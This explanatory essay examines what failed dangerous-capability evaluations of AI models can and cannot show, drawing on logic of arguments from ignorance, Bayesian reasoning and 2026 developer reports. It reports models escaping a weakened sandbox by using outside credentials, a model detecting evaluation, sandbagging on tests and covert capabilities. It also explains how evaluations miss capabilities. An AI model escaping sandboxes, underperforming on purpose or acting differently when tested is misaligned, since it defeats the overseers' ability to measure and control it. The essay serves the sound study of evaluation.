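# What negative capability evaluations show about untested deployment contexts

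## Negative results and the claims drawn from them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a well-protected computer system or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers of advanced models run these tests before release and use the results to decide who may use a model and under what restrictions. When a model fails, as it often does, the developer has to judge what the failure shows about conditions the tests left out, such as other users, other tools, more time, or more computing power.

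The phrase "argument from ignorance" can refer to the fallacy of treating missing evidence for a claim as proof that the claim is false, or to the sceptical argument that people do not know ordinary things because they cannot rule out certain ways of being wrong. A developer may commit the fallacy by concluding that a model is safe because tests did not find a dangerous capability. The sceptical argument puts in doubt whether anyone can know that a model is safe while some untested possibility of harm remains open.

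### Who runs the tests, and what counts as a negative result

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran most of its evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to its *System Card* (2026), the document that describes the models and reports their test results. Outside evaluators have little time. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had 10 business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks, mainly to judge how far the model would speed up AI research. METR drafted the summary of this work, and Anthropic could review and edit it. METR stated that it had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

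Anthropic's automated CVE Rediscovery benchmark tests how many of 1,829 already published software flaws a model can find. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Other tests need human participants. To assess the biological abilities of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had people use the model to work through research scenarios, one of them on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and graders scored their reports. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the results from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days,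 compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 on feasibility, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2, the higher of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

A negative result is an evaluation in which the model either did not show the capability or stayed below a stated threshold. A model can give a great deal of help and still stay below a threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict on CB-2 but complained that nobody had made clear what higher number would have changed it. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell how far below the threshold the model was.

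A few results are neither positive nor negative. In one test, a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training planned influence campaigns against simulated people, and its score fell within the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared to have hit its ceiling and the targets were not human.

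### Capability, propensity and context

A model's capability is what it can do under some realistic set of prompts, tools and effort, whether or not it tends to do it. Elicitation is the work of drawing out its best performance through better prompts, added tools, repeated attempts or further training. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 at first seemed unable to control the game Minecraft, but did so effectively once researchers had built suitable software around it. *Limitations*, part of a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, uses this case to show that a failed test is hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to elicit it.

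Propensity is how likely a model is to do something it is able to do. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, so a model may fail a hacking task because it refused to try rather than because it lacked the skill. Testers therefore remove the safeguards when they want to measure skill. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 to learn what the underlying model could do, and Fable 5.1, the same model with extra safeguards, to learn what ordinary users would encounter.

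A model can become less likely to do something while becoming more capable of doing it. Anthropic ran several models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, although Anthropic calls Mythos 5.2 its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering. The drop seems to reflect a change in the models' tendencies rather than their capabilities. This reading is uncertain, because Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

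A deployment context is a combination of users, inputs, tools, time, computing budget and surroundings in which people use a model after release. An evaluation samples some of these contexts, or imitations of them. A context is unsampled if the evaluation included none of its kind. *Limitations* gives the example of a medical-advice model that performs well on standard benchmarks but becomes dangerous in a clinic whose users lack the expertise to check its recommendations. Contexts are also very numerous, since at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

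Developers can narrow the range of deployment contexts by controlling access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two releases of the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is available to organisations that apply through a verification programme.

### Five claims from 300 failures

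Suppose that a developer gives a model a set of attack tasks, each of which consists in breaking into a computer system that the testers have prepared. The model makes 300 attempts, all in one sandbox and with one set of tools, and never succeeds. Five claims might follow, in order from the weakest to the strongest:

1. The model failed in these runs.
2. Its success rate is below a stated value on tasks and conditions drawn in the same way.
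3. It would fail in one specified untested context.
4. It would fail in every context that the planned deployment will bring.
5. It lacks the capability in any context.

Claim 1 records what happened, and anyone with the logs can check it. Claim 2 is a statistical estimate. For 300 failures, the usual upper limit on the success rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. This estimate applies to further runs, but only those of the same sort.

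Claim 3 moves to an untested context, such as a customer connecting the model to a commercial scanning tool and letting it work for a week, when the testers had allowed an hour. None of the 300 attempts took place under those conditions, so the developer needs a reason to think the difference does not matter. Claim 4 requires such a reason for every combination of users and tools that the release will bring, including those the developer has not thought of. Claim 5 also covers contexts outside the developer's plan, such as a thief copying the model and training it further on attack methods.

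Claim 5 is strong because of how capability is defined. A model has a capability if it can do the thing under *some* realistic conditions, so a single success shows that it has the capability, while saying it lacks the capability is a claim about *all* realistic conditions. *Limitations* states that evaluations can confirm that a model has an ability but cannot conclusively prove that it lacks one. This is correct, but it leaves open whether 300 failures, together with other knowledge about the model, could give good but inconclusive reason to believe claim 4 or claim 5.

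The claim a developer needs depends on how it argues for release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can include an inability argument, which is the argument that the system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even if it or a user tried. An inability argument for a particular release needs at least claim 4. A developer that cannot support claim 4 may rely on safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, and then has to show that the safeguards work.

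Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how much can depend on an inability premise. It makes an eight-claim argument about misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The first claim is that the models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Later claims concern matters such as the harm to expect from known misalignment and the chance that precautions would prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic lists as a limitation that the models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. By November Mythos 5.2 had shown stronger covert capabilities, but Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic judged them not strong enough to invalidate the argument.

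### What developers claimed in 2026

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons show most clearly which of the five claims a company is making. A model with CB-1 capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model with CB-2 capabilities could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026), Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

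That sentence mentions no tasks, tools or users, so it appears to be claim 5. The verb makes it milder, though, because treating a model as lacking an ability is a decision about precautions, which a company can make without being certain that the ability is absent. The stated grounds are narrower than the conclusion. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. The conclusion about Opus 5.5 therefore relies on the one about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had held "with some uncertainty" three weeks before. Still, a list of specific weaknesses is better evidence than a count of failures, because it offers an explanation of why the model falls short.

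The wording on cybersecurity is different. Anthropic wrote of Opus 5.5, "We see no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities." Taken literally, this is close to claim 1, that the company looked and did not find any. A reader can easily take it as claim 5, that the model cannot develop such capabilities, which is a stronger claim than seeing no sign that it can. The statement's value as evidence depends on how hard the company looked.

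By contrast, OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level in cybersecurity for its model GPT-6 Astra. Under the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches this level if, without human guidance, it can either find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended real-world systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal.

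With those words OpenAI declined to assert claim 5. Because of this doubt, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended automatic monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. Companies had reasoned the same way about biology in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several released new models that year with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop weapons. Under such a rule, failing to rule out a danger is enough reason for a developer to take precautions.

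OpenAI went on to assess Astra with automated benchmarks and expert judgement (*Path to Astra*). On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". This qualification does not weaken the finding, because success under one set of conditions is enough to show a capability. By contrast, OpenAI's assessment of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but not Critical is sound only if no realistic set of tools and access would have enabled them to reach the Critical threshold.

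The most recent assessments are from November and concern Mythos 5.2. Anthropic maintained that the model did not reach the second tier of its cybersecurity scale, which covers fully autonomous operations with newly developed attack methods. Mowshowitz again asked what result would have changed the company's mind. METR, which had tested an early version of the model, made a more limited statement, closest to claim 3, about one use at one company. It said "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that the model can fully automate AI research and development at Anthropic.

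Anthropic's threshold for AI research was a doubling of the pace of its progress due to AI. The company said it believed that internal use of Mythos 5.2 had not had that effect. Mowshowitz objected that a recent estimate for another internal model of roughly similar ability put the acceleration at 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, so a true value above 2 could not be ruled out. One day after the release, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold after all. The threshold can be met by acceleration that the company either observes or expects, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

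## When arguing from missing evidence is a fallacy

Anthropic said it saw no indication of novel offensive capabilities in Opus 5.5. Concluding from this missing evidence that the model lacks those capabilities is an argument from ignorance, which logicians have distrusted for more than three centuries.

John Locke gave the argument from ignorance its Latin name, *argumentum ad ignorantiam*, in 1690. He meant a debating tactic in which one side demands that the other either accept its proof or produce a better one. Textbooks of informal logic now use the term more widely, for concluding that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or that it is true because nobody has shown it to be false.

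The standard example of the fallacy of arguing from missing evidence is the claim that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they do not. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) compares it with the argument that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. Both arguments rest on missing evidence, but the drug argument seems acceptable, and scientists routinely reason that way.

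Some philosophers reject both. Cummings (2020), in *Arguing from Ignorance*, a chapter on medical reasoning, surveys these critics, including Robinson, who holds that ignorance is a reason to suspend judgement and never a reason to take a side. She replies that they expect knowledge to be beyond all possible doubt, a standard nobody meets. Walton (1995), in *Arguments from Ignorance*, covers good uses of the argument in everyday conversation and bad ones, such as those in the Salem witchcraft trials. He argues that missing knowledge is often a good reason to accept a conclusion tentatively, so that people can act before they know everything.

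### What the bare argument leaves out

Applied to an AI model, the bare argument runs:

- Nobody has found evidence that the model has the capability.
- Therefore the model lacks the capability.

Someone who had never tested the model could argue in exactly this way. The repaired argument adds a premise:

- If the model had the capability, the tests would probably have shown it.
- The tests did not show it.
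- Therefore the model probably lacks the capability.

The added line is the detection premise. An example from Walton, retold by Hahn and colleagues, shows its role. A traveller checks whether the 13:00 train from London to Newcastle stops at Hatfield, does not find Hatfield in the timetable, and concludes that the train does not stop there. This is reasonable because timetables list every stop. If the traveller then notices that the timetable is out of date or missing a page, there is no longer good reason for the conclusion, even though the traveller still has no evidence that the train stops at Hatfield.

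Cummings splits this premise into two conditions. The closed world assumption is that the record contains all the relevant information about its subject. The extensive search criterion requires that someone has searched the record as fully as possible. If a city tests 10,000 restaurant workers for hepatitis A, but reviewers look at only 2,500 of the results, all from the north of the city, the search is incomplete even if the record is complete. An evaluation of an AI model can fail either condition. If the tasks give the model no chance to use a skill, the record lacks evidence about that skill, and if testers read only a few of the logs, they may overlook a success.

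Cummings's main example of a failed argument is the British response to BSE, a fatal brain disease of cattle. In the 1980s officials encouraged people to go on eating beef because there was no evidence that the disease could pass to humans. Diseases of this type take years to produce symptoms, so there would have been no human cases in the early months of the epidemic whether or not BSE could spread to people. Their absence therefore did not favor either possibility. It is harder to say how long a wait would have been enough, and Cummings leaves open whether even 30 years without a case would have been long enough.

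Cummings is too generous with another example, a systematic review that found no evidence from randomised trials that speech therapy helps children with a certain speech disorder. She treats the conclusion that the therapy does not work as strongly warranted. But the review's finding would also be true if nobody had run a trial, or if every trial had been too small to detect a benefit. A thorough literature search shows that the evidence is missing, but the detection premise also requires that someone ran studies capable of finding a benefit.

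Tuzet (2015) warns against the related mistake of confusing an absence of evidence with the negative evidence that a test provides. A developer that has run no biology tests on a model has an absence of evidence about its biological abilities, while a developer whose model failed such tests has negative evidence, which may be strong or nearly worthless. Both can truthfully say "We have no evidence that the model can do this," so an outsider who reads only that sentence cannot tell whether the model was tested.

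### How much a negative result counts

Probability theory gives a definite meaning to the word "probably" in the detection premise. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, proposed that textbook cases such as the ghosts are weak arguments of an otherwise legitimate kind. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Bayesian approach to informal argument fallacies*, extended the idea to circular and slippery-slope arguments, and argued that the bad examples are weak because of their content rather than their form.

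Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a model has a dangerous capability. Let *m* be the probability that a capable model would pass through the tests unnoticed. Assume that there are no false positives, so that a model without the capability always gets a negative result. After a negative result, the probability that the model is capable is:

*p* × *m* / (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*)

If the prior probability *p* is 0.3 and the test would miss a capable model 10% of the time, the formula gives 0.03 / 0.73, or about 0.04. If the test would miss one 80% of the time, the formula gives 0.24 / 0.94, or about 0.26. The same test result nearly removes the suspicion in the first case but barely reduces it in the second.

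The likelihood ratio expresses this difference in a single number. It is the probability of the result if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Here a negative result has a probability of 1 if the model lacks the capability and *m* if it has it, so the ratio in favour of absence is 1/*m*. That makes 10 for the good test and 1.25 for the poor one. A ratio of 1 means that the result is no evidence at all. Two people who disagree about the prior can still agree on the ratio, and each can apply it to a prior of their own:

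| Chance that a capable model passes unnoticed | Likelihood ratio for absence | Probability of capability after a negative result, from a prior of 0.05 | From a prior of 0.3 | From a prior of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 50% | 2 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 1.25 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The table also shows why the repaired argument can fail even when its stated premises are true. If the prior is high enough, a model may still be more likely than not to have the capability after a good test has failed to find it. From a prior of 0.95, a negative result on the 10% test leaves the probability at about 0.66. The repaired argument therefore also has an unstated premise, that the capability was not very likely to begin with, which may be false for a model that improves on one already near a threshold.

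Testers are also rarely sure of the miss rate *m*. Suppose they think there is a four-in-five chance that their tests miss only 10% of capable models, and a one-in-five chance that something went wrong and the tests miss 80%. The overall chance of a miss is then 0.24. With a prior of 0.3, a negative result leaves a probability of about 0.09 that the model is capable, more than double the roughly 0.04 it would be if testers were sure of the 10% miss rate.

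The assumption of no false positives is nearly true for many capability tests, because a model that breaks into a system has shown that it can, unless it had memorised the solution. Hahn and colleagues show that, starting from even odds, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one if the test does better than chance and has a lower false-positive rate than false-negative rate. Capability tests usually meet these conditions, and one clear success can outweigh hundreds of failures. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026), a Microsoft paper on testing AI products, gives the example of a model that provides usable help with a chemical weapon. A single verified case may be enough to justify restricting access, whatever the failure rate.

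In February 1942 Earl Warren, then attorney general of California, told a congressional hearing that the lack of sabotage on the west coast was the most ominous sign of all, because it convinced him that the enemy was waiting for its moment. But the likelihood ratio could not favor a plot, because the absence of sabotage was practically certain if there were no saboteurs and could not have been more likely if there were some. The absence was at most weak evidence against a plot. Critics of AI developers risk the same mistake if they treat a model's failure as a sign of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. If incapable models never pass the test, failure alone can never raise the probability that the model is capable. It can only lower that probability while increasing the share of it that sandbagging accounts for. A critic who suspects sandbagging needs other evidence,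 such as a sudden drop in the model's scores when a task looks like a test.

People's judgments of such arguments fit the theory fairly well. Hahn and colleagues had 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rate, from 0 to 10, how convinced one of the speakers should be. Positive arguments scored 4.53 on average and negative ones 4.27. Changing the source of the evidence from a street interview to a research body raised the average from 3.21 to 5.58, a difference about nine times as large. These ratings measure what people find convincing, which is not always what should convince them, but they count against the idea that people reject negative evidence as such.

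### Nets, trials and severe tests

Philosophers of science often use the example of a fishing net. Someone draws a net through a lake and catches only fish longer than ten inches. If the net could hold small fish, this would be strong evidence that the lake has none. Even if only half the fish in the lake were small, ten fish in a row would all be large only about once in a thousand times. But if the mesh is so wide that small fish swim through it, the catch will contain only large fish whatever is in the lake. The likelihood ratio is then 1, however often the person casts the net. Similarly, if a sandbox lacks a tool the model would need for a task, the model will fail whether or not it could do the task with that tool, so even a thousand failures are not evidence that it lacks the capability.

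In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) objected to calling a medical trial "negative" when the difference between two treatments is not statistically significant. By convention, this means that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large more than 5% of the time. One trial compared the drug octreotide with an injection treatment for bleeding veins. It enrolled 100 patients although a calculation had estimated that it needed 1,800, so it had only a 5% chance of finding a significant difference if a worthwhile one existed. Its researchers nevertheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective.

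The trial gave little support to that conclusion. It would produce a non-significant result about 95% of the time whether the treatments differed by a worthwhile amount or not at all, so the likelihood ratio is about 1, as with the wide net. The confidence interval, the range of differences compatible with the data, extended to 20 percentage points in the cure rate.

This trial was extreme, but small trials were common. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 non-significant trials from 1978–9, of which only 30% were large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference between treatments. Nearly a decade after their first article, Altman and Bland (2004) described another example of the fallacy in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, a study that dismissed adenoid surgery for ear infections although its data were compatible with an 18% absolute reduction in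 risk.

A "negative" clinical trial result can be strong evidence that a treatment does not work or fair evidence that it does. *Bayesian probabilistic statements for communicating clinical trial results* (Efthimiou, Chalkou and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 169 non-significant outcomes from trials published in 2021. In 26 of them, or 15%, the probability that the new treatment was better than the control exceeded 90%. These figures assume no prior knowledge about the treatments, although a sceptical prior changed the results only slightly for the outcomes on which the researchers tried it. But another analysis of the same outcomes, *Evidence of lack of treatment efficacy derived from statistically non-significant results* (2023), found that about half gave a likelihood ratio above 100 in favour of no effect over a clinically meaningful one. "Did not reach the threshold" in a system card is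 similarly ambiguous unless the developer also reports how likely a dangerous model was to reach it.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, sets a similar requirement without using prior probabilities. In her view, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, one that would very probably have gone worse for the claim if it were false. The requirement matters most when a low probability comes mainly from the prior and nobody notices. Suppose everyone thinks a model has only a 5% chance of being capable, and a test that misses 80% of capable models then finds nothing. The probability is now 0.04, the same as after the much better test with a prior of 0.3. But nearly all of that confidence existed before the test, and by Mayo's standard the test added almost nothing. A developer that cites this negative result is relying mainly on its earlier opinion of the model.

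That opinion may be well founded. We don't need a severe test to believe that a small, old model will fail a hard task. Severity is a better guide to how much evidence a test adds than to what we should believe overall. Severity depends on the claim as well as the test. An hour of attempts in a sandbox may severely test the claim that a model cannot solve those tasks within an hour, but barely test the claim that it could not solve them in a week.

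In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence*, Brewer objects to the rule that absence of evidence counts only when finding evidence was highly expected. The rule cannot make sense of research on the Earth's distant past, where researchers reason from missing traces although they had little hope of finding any. Brewer argues instead that such reasoning is warranted because it gives researchers a framework for investigating further hypotheses, for instance about why the traces are missing. The objection works against the rule but not against the likelihood ratio, which exceeds 1 whenever a trace was at all more likely to turn up if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Brewer's proposal does suggest that a weak negative result in AI testing is a good reason to find out why the model failed, but a ratio slightly above 1 still cannot support a confident conclusion.

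### The burden of proof

Often someone has to decide even though neither side has strong evidence. A burden of proof is a rule about who must produce evidence and what happens if they do not. Criminal courts acquit a defendant when the prosecution has not proved guilt, which doesn't require anyone to believe the defendant is innocent. In some settings, as Tuzet puts it, missing evidence triggers a normative presumption, a rule about how to proceed.

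This may explain why some arguments from ignorance appear sound without a detection premise. The article *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* claims that such cases exist, and that an approach concerned only with knowledge cannot account for them. A trial verdict is a plausible example. "The prosecution has not proved its case, so the court must acquit" is a good argument even where the police would often have failed to find the evidence, because its conclusion is about what the court should do. Concluding that the defendant did not commit the crime would require the detection premise.

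For AI models, the dispute is whether a developer must show that its model is safe or a critic must show that it is dangerous. The best case for putting the burden on developers is that a mistaken release might do severe and permanent harm, while a mistaken delay usually postpones benefits. Developers also hold most of the evidence, because they control the model, the computing power and the time available for testing. An outsider such as METR, which had 10 business days with Opus 5.5, may miss a danger that the company could have found. Medicine already works this way for new drugs, and Altman and Bland think it usually reasonable to refuse a new treatment until there is positive evidence in its favour. In August 1995, they also doubted that "no evidence" was a good enough reason for inaction on threats to public health, citing the possible spread of BSE to humans as one example. The following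 March, the British government announced a probable link between BSE and a new form of a fatal human brain disease.

The best case for the other side is that nobody can prove safety in every context. Requiring such proof would stop harmless releases along with dangerous ones, and people would lose benefits such as tools that help defenders find flaws in their own systems. Requiring critics to name a danger also gives testers something specific to look for. If critics can call the evidence insufficient without saying what would be sufficient, a developer can never satisfy them. Mowshowitz made the reverse complaint about Anthropic, that it had not said which results would change its verdict on CB-2.

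These are good objections to a demand for certainty, but they are weaker against a demand for evidence of a stated strength, which a developer can sometimes meet. For harms that are severe and hard to reverse, it seems better to place that more limited burden on the developer.

Shifting the burden of proof changes how low the probability of danger must be to justify release. If releasing a dangerous model would do 99 times as much damage as needlessly restricting a safe one, restriction has the lower expected damage whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1%, because at that point 0.01 × 99 equals 0.99 × 1. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. A negative result that leaves a 4% probability of danger would therefore justify restriction in the first case and release in the second, even though the likelihood ratio of 10 that produced it is the same in both.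 For the same reason, Palia and colleagues hold that evidence sufficient for one decision may be insufficient for another, and they want developers to name the person who accepts the remaining uncertainty.

The burden of proof can still affect what evidence there will be. A company that may release a model whenever its tests find nothing has little reason to test hard, whereas one that must show its tests would have found a danger has reason to improve them. This can change the quality of future tests, but not of a poor test that the company has already run.

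Arguing from missing evidence is a fallacy when it mistakes the default for a finding. If nobody has shown that a model is dangerous, some rules may allow its release, but it does not follow that the model is safe. The reverse mistake is to treat a precaution as proof of danger. When OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it had a reason to tighten controls, but it did not have grounds to say that the model met the threshold until September, after further assessment.

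### A criterion, applied to the five claims

Drawing a conclusion from a negative evaluation is a fallacy when the person has no good reason to think the tests would probably have turned out differently if the conclusion were false. Someone with such a reason may still be wrong, but is arguing from evidence. The same set of failures can meet this standard for one conclusion but not for another. A weak result is also legitimate evidence if it is reported as weak. The poor test in the worked example justifies lowering the probability that the capability is present from 0.3 to 0.26, but it would be a fallacy to conclude from that test that the capability is absent.

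Claim 1, that the model failed in these 300 runs, is not an argument from ignorance because it only describes the recorded results, though those results have to be accurate. Palia and colleagues point out that an agent's report of having done something does not prove that it did it, and that testers have to check the resulting state of the system. Recorded failures can also be wrong, since a scoring program that looks for one kind of break-in may record a different kind as a failure.

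Claim 2, that the success rate is below a stated value under the same conditions, meets the criterion if the testers drew the attempts in the way the claim assumes. If the rate were well above 1%, 300 independent attempts would very probably have included a success. Palia and colleagues go further, accepting zero observed failures as evidence of absence only if the testers can justify which population they sampled, how they sampled it and what they assumed about exposure. (Their "failures" are a product's unsafe outcomes, which here would be successful attacks.) This is right as a rule about estimating rates, but it is too strong if taken literally, because zero successes on a well-chosen set of hard tasks can lower the probability of a capability even if nobody can say what population the tasks represent.

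Claim 3 requires a different detection premise. The developer needs a reason to think that a model able to succeed with a commercial scanner and a week would probably also have succeeded in an hour without the scanner. The 300 failures do not provide that reason, because the model would also have failed every time if it needed the extra time and the scanner to succeed. Inferring claim 3 from the count alone is therefore fallacious. The inference is stronger if the tests were more favourable to the model than the untested context will be, for example if testers gave it the scanner and two weeks, because a model that would succeed in the harder conditions should then have succeeded in the easier ones.

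The inference to claim 4 fails if the extra tools or users in even one planned context would make a difference that the tests could not have revealed. A developer that infers claim 4 from 300 failures in one sandbox commits the fallacy, even if claim 4 is true.

To support claim 5, the tests must have been able to expose anything the model can do under any realistic conditions. Failures under one set of conditions, however many, give no reason to believe the tests could do this. Knowing why the model fails might, if the cause is a weakness that better tools and further training would be unlikely to fix. The strength of Anthropic's verdict on Opus 5.5 and CB-2 therefore depends on how lasting the weaknesses behind it are.

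## Whether the tests would have found the capability

The detection premise is that the tests would probably have shown a capability if the model had it. This premise can be false even for the conditions the testers sampled. A model that can break into a system may fail in the sandbox because the prompt was poor or the budget ran out. The scoring program may also miss a success, or the model may recognise the test and deliberately underperform.

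Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers state and defend their reasons for thinking that nothing of this kind happened. The two researchers, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, list three assumptions behind a claim that an existing model lacks dangerous abilities:

- The evaluators have considered every route by which the model could cause harm (comprehensive threat modelling).
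- A model that fails the test task cannot do the dangerous task that it stands in for (proxy validity).
- The evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities (adequate elicitation).

They add seven assumptions for forecasts about future models, for example that milder "precursor" abilities will appear before the dangerous ones, and early enough for developers to stop. They propose that developers publish and justify each of their assumptions, that outside experts review them, and that development halt if the justifications are inadequate.

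Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to defend the three assumptions when the danger comes from people misusing a model, because testers then only need to match what those people could do. They see no clear way to defend proxy validity or adequate elicitation when the danger comes from a model acting on its own, because the model might work in ways no human tester thought to try. They do not claim their list of assumptions is complete, and it leaves out scoring, which can record a success as a failure.

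### Weak elicitation and Project Naptime

In 2024 Meta released CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests that included finding and exploiting flaws in how programs handle memory. None of the language models tested did well, and Meta's researchers concluded that such models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the tests were unrealistically hard. The prompt contained a program's source code and required a single answer in a fixed format, with no room for reasoning. Their system, Naptime, let models form a guess, try it and correct it, as a human researcher would. It gave them a code browser, a debugger for watching the program run, a Python interpreter for calculations, and an automatic check on whether an attempt had worked. Each attempt could take up to 16 steps.

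The gain was largest on the "buffer overflow" tests, in which a model must write past the end of a reserved area of memory to change the program's output. Meta had reported a score of 0.05 out of 1 for OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand reran the original prompt and compared it with Naptime, counting the best of several attempts:

| Model and method | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
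|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT 3.5 Turbo, original prompt | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| GPT 3.5 Turbo, Naptime | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

With the original prompt, the stronger and weaker models scored almost the same even after 20 attempts. The test did not distinguish a model that could solve every task from one that solved few, so a low score was very weak evidence of inability.

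More attempts with the original prompt would not have fixed the test, because every success was a partial solution worth 0.5, and Glazunov and Brand expected the score to level off at about that value. Testers who ran the prompt thousands of times could have mistaken this plateau for the model's limit.

Small changes to the prompt also mattered. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.26 with Naptime after 20 attempts, and up to 0.72 when one more sentence in the prompt told it to find a vulnerability and exploit it. Glazunov and Brand expected that sentence to help GPT 3.5 Turbo as well, so its scores in the table may be too low.

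Meta's conclusion about the practical effect of these models may still have been true. Glazunov and Brand themselves thought that the technology needed substantial progress before it could affect the daily work of security researchers, partly because the benchmark programs always contain a flaw, whereas researchers have to search real software for one. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of developers' published test results, similarly argues that GPT-4 Turbo was not dangerous but that Meta's reason for thinking so was wrong.

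### Too few attempts or too small a budget

Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model may use on a task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised that limit for models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the team work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. They ran six models on five benchmarks and added earlier AISI data from two cybersecurity tests, bringing the total to 12 models. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran out of space for it and could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. On the five main benchmarks, each model had ten attempts at every task, and in half of those attempts it was told whether its answers were correct.

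The benefit of going beyond the usual budget differed greatly among the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
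| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks rose little, partly because testers already allow large budgets for them. AISI's summary of the research, *More compute, more capability*, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks, but measures it starting from 1 million tokens.

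A performance ceiling would matter most for safety in cybersecurity, but the tests there mostly did not find one. On 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that about 8% of the tasks were solvable only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker could easily afford that, but a tester who must repeat many tasks many times would pay much more.

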